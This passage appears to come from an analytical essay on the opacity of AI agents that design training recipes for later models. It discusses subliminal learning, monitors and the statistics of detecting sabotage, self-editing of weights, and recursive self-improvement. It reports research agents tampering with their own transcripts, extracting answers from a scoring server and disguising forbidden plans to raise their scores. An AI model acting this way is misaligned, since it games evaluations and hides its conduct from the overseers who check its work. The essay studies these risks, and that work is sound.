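Readers could see where the data came from in most of Chen and colleagues' methods, because the recipe included the program that generated them. About 74 per cent of the methods used text written by the target model. The monitor rejected any training data that the agent had distilled from itself or from another frontier model. Chen and colleagues introduced this rule to ensure that improvements came from the method, but it should also make it harder for an agent to pass its traits to the target model.

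Evidence other than origin can also be useful. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that matched how often the biased teacher used each number but were otherwise random. In Pythia, these lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, so some of the signal was in the frequencies. An engineer who had numbers from an unbiased copy of the teacher could compare the frequencies. In four larger OLMo models, however, the lists produced only 5 to 36 per cent of the effect.

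*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data. Outcome-focused methods may therefore catch some of what a reader would miss. But cryptographers have proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some planted flaws cannot be found by inspecting the finished model.

### Blind search can mislead people too

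Someone might object that people have no special reason to distrust a language model, because blind searches also produce designs that pass tests and then misbehave, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

As the objection says, testing is still necessary when an evolutionary search replaces a language model. But the organisms evolved to pass Ofria's test because the test decided which of them survived. A fresh, independent inspection that doesn't affect a blind search's score can't shape its designs this way, so it should catch their flaws at roughly the usual rate.

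The same check may work less well on a language model's designs, because the model can anticipate it. The agent that planned to vary its wording took a reviewer's likely reaction into account. To judge how much an inspection proves, an engineer needs to know what information about the inspection could have reached the designer. She can usually work this out for a blind search from the code that calculates the score, but for a language model she would also have to consider its prompt, tools and training text.

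### Has an agent sabotaged a design?

A more sceptical objection is that deliberate sabotage by a design agent remains hypothetical. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, by which he means secretly pursuing power while misleading people about their aims. He still takes the possibility seriously because a saboteur chooses flaws that undermine safety, so missing one would usually do more harm than missing an ordinary mistake.

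Evidence of misconduct has grown since then. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's agents extracted correct answers from a scoring server in Wen and colleagues' study, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study disguised forbidden plans. But OpenAI's agents were not designing an AI system at the time, and the agents in the two design studies were trying to raise their scores. None of these reports describes an agent that planted a harmful flaw in another model for its own purposes.

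Chen and colleagues' study provides little evidence about how common such sabotage is, because their monitor was given a list of ways to gain a better score unfairly, such as reading hidden test data or forging results. Planting a flaw that did not affect the agent's score would not have fitted any of the listed categories.

Even a monitor that did look for sabotage and found none would leave some doubt. Suppose it examined *n* independent transcripts and would notice each case with probability *d*. If sabotage occurred in a share *p* of them, the chance of finding none would be

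$$(1 - pd)^n \approx e^{-npd}$$

This is below 5 per cent when *p* is greater than about 3/(*nd*). With 1,601 transcripts and a perfect monitor, finding nothing would be good evidence that sabotage occurred in less than 0.2 per cent of them. If the monitor detected only one case in ten, the limit would be 1.9 per cent. In practice the evidence would be even weaker, because the transcripts came from the same model in similar conditions, so they were not independent.

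The lack of known cases is a good reason not to treat every language model as a saboteur, but a weaker reason to ignore the design process. Concealed shortcuts and subliminal learning can both put something into a readable design that a reviewer would miss, and neither requires intent to harm.

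## Is an AI designer's opacity a new kind of opacity?

There is a simple argument that an AI designer's opacity is not new. A language model is the result of a known search, in which gradient descent adjusted the weights to reduce a stated error. People cannot explain how those weights produce a particular proposal, but that is the outcome opacity of the earlier search. The AI designer's process opacity would then be the same problem, carried into a new search in which the model is the designer.

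The argument stretches the term "outcome opacity" from designs to weights, but it is largely right about where a designer's opacity comes from. It doesn't cover what happens when unexplained models keep designing their successors, or what people lose when they no longer design AI themselves.

### Two rounds

In a hypothetical example, a company's engineers write a training recipe and use it to train a language model by gradient descent. They store every batch of text and every setting, so they could recompute any change to any weight. They still cannot explain why the finished model answers as it does.

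The engineers then ask this model for a better recipe to train its successor. It suggests a warm-up of 2,000 steps instead of 1,000. The new recipe gives a lower validation loss, so they keep it.

A colleague asks why the model suggested 2,000 steps. The engineers have the prompt, the software and the random seed, and are missing only an explanation of how the weights turned the prompt into that number. If someone had explained the model after the first round, the engineers could answer.

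The colleague also asks why 2,000 warm-up steps work better than 1,000. The engineers would have to train with several warm-up lengths and see when training becomes unstable, because an explanation of the model's weights would not answer the question.

In general, if *D*ₜ is the recipe in round *t* and *M*ₜ the model that people train with it,

$$M_t = \text{Train}(D_t), \qquad D_{t+1} = \text{Propose}(M_t, \text{prompt}_t)$$

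The unexplained model *M*ₜ is the outcome of the training and also the designer of the next recipe.

Researchers have already tried automating the design step on a small scale. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) had language models propose ways to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model for mathematics and to train a 124-million-parameter model faster. The resulting models were presumably too small to serve as designers themselves.

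### Where the argument falls short

Explaining a model's weights might not provide a reason for a particular design. Suppose researchers discover that, given the engineers' prompt, the model suggests 2,000 steps with a probability of 40 per cent, 1,000 with 35 per cent and 4,000 with 25 per cent, and they trace these figures to how often each number appears in published recipes. The software then drew 2,000 at random. This would fully explain the proposal but give no reason to prefer 2,000 to 4,000. It would be about as useful as knowing that a random number generator produced a dropout rate of 0.07 on draw 617.

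If an agent has worked on a recipe for a week, its proposals depend on the experiments, error messages and notes in its context as well as on its weights. The weights stay the same all week, so the engineers would also need the run record to explain why it proposed one thing on Monday and another on Friday.

Opacity can be more worrying in one system than in another even when it has the same source. An image classifier and a language model may both be unexplained results of gradient descent, but only the language model can tailor a design to what it predicts a reviewer will check.

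### A model that edits its own weights

The argument assumes that gradient descent produced the designer's weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, studied a case where this is only partly true. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, access to its own weights. The model could write code to read and change the weights, and it could run itself up to 20 times, for example to test an edit on practice problems. The software blocked gradients and optimizers.

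In one experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong noise. The copy then solved none of 200 mathematics problems. The researchers told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupt.

The model first attributed the problem to the earliest layers and tried edits that did not help. It then compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with that matrix's median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in any other. The model capped the weights at 15 times the median in the damaged matrix and 19 others.

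This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy rose to 55.0 per cent. The changes to the other 19 matrices did not repair the copy by themselves. The model had therefore found the fault, but its other changes undid much of the repair. The researchers could show this by ablation without knowing why the model had changed the other matrices.

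The model also edited its own undamaged weights. In its best session, it raised a setting called the time-step bias by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose partly because fewer answers reached the length limit. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. But this doesn't explain why a higher bias would help the model stop.

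The edited model's weights come from gradient descent and from changes that an opaque model selected. By the same argument, the edited model's opacity can still be traced back to a known search, because gradient descent produced the model that made the edits, but doing so takes one more step.

The chain did not grow further in these experiments because every session started from the original weights and each new edit replaced the last. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a system in which edits accumulate. If an edited model solves more held-out problems, the system keeps the edit, and the edited model then reads its own changed weights and writes the next edit.

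### What builds up over many rounds

Suppose that each round adds one unexplained change to a training recipe, and that each change has a 2 per cent chance of failing when engineers train a much larger model. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 changes fails is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The engineers would then have to find out which of the 50 was responsible. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on automating the later stages of a language model's training, notes that choices at different stages are often so closely linked that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one change.

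Useless changes can build up too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, consider a loop that tests 99 proposals, none of which is any better or worse than the starting system. It accepts a proposal whenever its noisy score is the highest so far. If the errors are independent, the *i*-th score has a 1/*i* chance of being the highest so far, counting the starting system's score as the first. The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

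$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

The score has gone up and the recipe has about four new parts, but nothing has improved.

If engineers explain each design before they use it, neither problem builds up in this way. They know what conditions each part depends on, can check whether those conditions still hold, and can remove parts that do nothing. The explanation has to cover any training data that an earlier model wrote, since subliminal learning can pass on traits through data that look harmless.

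The models themselves would remain opaque, as networks trained with human-written recipes already are. Training produces new weights in every round, so even a complete explanation of one model might not apply to the next.

Explanations written by AI systems may not be enough. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims "resist auditing".

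It is also hard to tell whether the designer is improving from one round to the next. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give the example of two systems that start with the same score. Any designer can improve system A by 0.1 and system B by 0.8. If an early designer works on A and a later one works on B, the later designer looks eight times as good, although the two are equally capable. To compare them fairly, researchers have to give both designers the same starting system and the same budget.

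Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies of self-improving AI systems. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improvement procedure, only four made this comparison. Of the 90 that called their own systems recursively self-improving, 22 per cent repeated the whole process and independently evaluated the results of at least two runs. A language model did much of the classification and made more mistakes than a human coder. But the share was lower, at 14 per cent, in a random sample that people checked.

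### "Divine benevolence"

People were using components they could not explain long before AI systems began to design them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed part of the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In the standard version, this part multiplies its input *x* by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies the result by another matrix. One of Shazeer's variants, SwiGLU, uses three matrices:

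$$\text{standard: } \max(xW_1, 0)\,W_2 \qquad \text{SwiGLU: } \big(\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

Swish is a smooth function that resembles max(*z*, 0), and ⊗ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, so one list acts as a gate that controls how much of the other gets through. To make the comparison fair, Shazeer reduced the width of this part from 3,072 to 2,048, so that the three matrices had the same number of weights as the original two.

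Log-perplexity fell from 1.677 to 1.636 with SwiGLU and to 1.633 with the similar GEGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

The joke accurately described what people knew. Developers still adopted SwiGLU widely, and they had good evidence that such gates work. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports a separate comparison in which GEGLU reduced the loss from the standard Transformer's 1.865 to 1.807. In the same comparison, the Evolved Transformer, which came from an evolutionary search, had a slightly worse loss than the standard version, at 1.890, but used less computation.

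Six years after Shazeer's paper, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, offered a partial explanation. The speed of gradient descent depends on the condition number κ, which is roughly the ratio between the curvatures of the error surface in its steepest and shallowest directions. These are the same two curvatures that determine the best learning rate for a straight-line fit. After *t* steps, the loss satisfies

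$$L_t \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t L_0$$

This guarantees that the loss halves about every 69 steps if κ is 100, and about every seven if κ is 10. Lyu and colleagues show that, for a simple two-layer network with *n* random training examples of *d* numbers each, κ scales as *n*/*d* without a gate and *n*/*d*² with one, so the gate should speed up training. In experiments on larger models, including GPT-2, the gate made little difference to the gap between training and test error, which suggests that faster training is its main benefit.

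A proof about two-layer networks and random data does not fully explain why gates help a large language model, but it would explain just as much if a language model had invented SwiGLU.

We know a little about how Shazeer arrived at the design. His paper shows that he took a gated layer from 2016 and replaced its function with others already in use. It does not explain why he thought this was worth trying, and he might not have been able to say.

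### A double standard?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People often misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. The paper is about decisions such as whether to grant bail or a loan, but the same argument could be made about AI design. If human designers are just as opaque as AI designers, the opacity of AI designers may be no special cause for concern.

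The philosopher Scott Hill opposes this reasoning in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. In his reconstruction, the argument assumes that if opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them. This assumption is doubtful for AI design, because two designers can be equally opaque even though one's work is much easier for other people to check. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations in *Algorithmic and human decision making*.

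Zerilli and colleagues think that the standard of explanation should generally depend on what is at stake, not on who or what makes the decision. By that rule, a training recipe for a very powerful model would need a good explanation even if a person had written it.

Reviewers can ask either a human designer or a language model how an idea came about, and either may give a false account. But a human colleague usually stays with a project for years, so reviewers can compare her answers with what she does later and learn when to rely on them. If they question a language model in a new session, it may have no information about the earlier session except what is in the log.

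People also share training and incentives with their reviewers. A reviewer knows which mistakes are common in the field, and a colleague who fakes a result risks her career. Zerilli and colleagues reply that machines don't need such incentives because nothing can tempt them to behave badly. That may be true of a program that predicts whether someone will repay a loan, but it isn't true of the research agents that disguised forbidden plans to get better scores. Shared training also has a drawback, because colleagues who learned from the same textbooks may overlook the same errors.

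Speed is probably the most important difference, and it would matter even if an AI designer reported its reasons perfectly. Researchers spent six years looking for an explanation of SwiGLU, but that was only one well-known gap in their understanding. The sessions behind the largest gains in Fan and colleagues' study each took only a few hours on one graphics processor. Of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, three led the model to submit an edit. If a company ran one such session a day for six years and the model submitted edits at the same rate, the company would have about 820 edits to explain.

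### Reasons that nobody holds

When people design something, they usually learn why its parts are the way they are. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur calls this knowledge the programmers' theory and considers it more important than the program itself. Someone who has this theory can explain how the program relates to the task, justify each part and see how best to change the program when the task changes.

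Naur describes a team that wrote a good compiler, a program that translates code into computer instructions. A second team, which wanted to extend it, received the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice. In several important cases, the second team proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, even though the documentation discussed at length the features they should have used. The original team saw the problem immediately and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original team's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

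In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and people discover that it is dead only when they need to change it. A training recipe from an AI agent could be dead from the start. Engineers could read every line and train excellent models with it, and still not know whether an odd constant is essential or left over from an abandoned experiment.

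One might reply that the language model holds the theory. Naur believed that only people could, but he described holding a theory in terms of what someone can do, and a language model can answer questions about code and suggest changes. But a model that has only the code and the log is in much the same position as the second compiler team. Engineers could test the model by asking it to extend the recipe and checking whether the extension uses the recipe's existing structure.

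Naur claimed that it is "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from its documentation alone. This seems too strong for short programs. Researchers worked out a theory of Lion from its update rule, although the evolutionary search that found Lion produced no theory of it. But Lion is a few lines long, whereas one of Naur's examples is an industrial monitoring system with about 200,000 lines.

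Naur recommended that a new team facing a dead program usually discard the text and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would probably take no more work than reviving it. Engineers could similarly take the main idea of an agent's recipe and build their own version, adding each further part only when they can justify it. They would lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive, but someone would know what to change when the recipe failed on a larger model.
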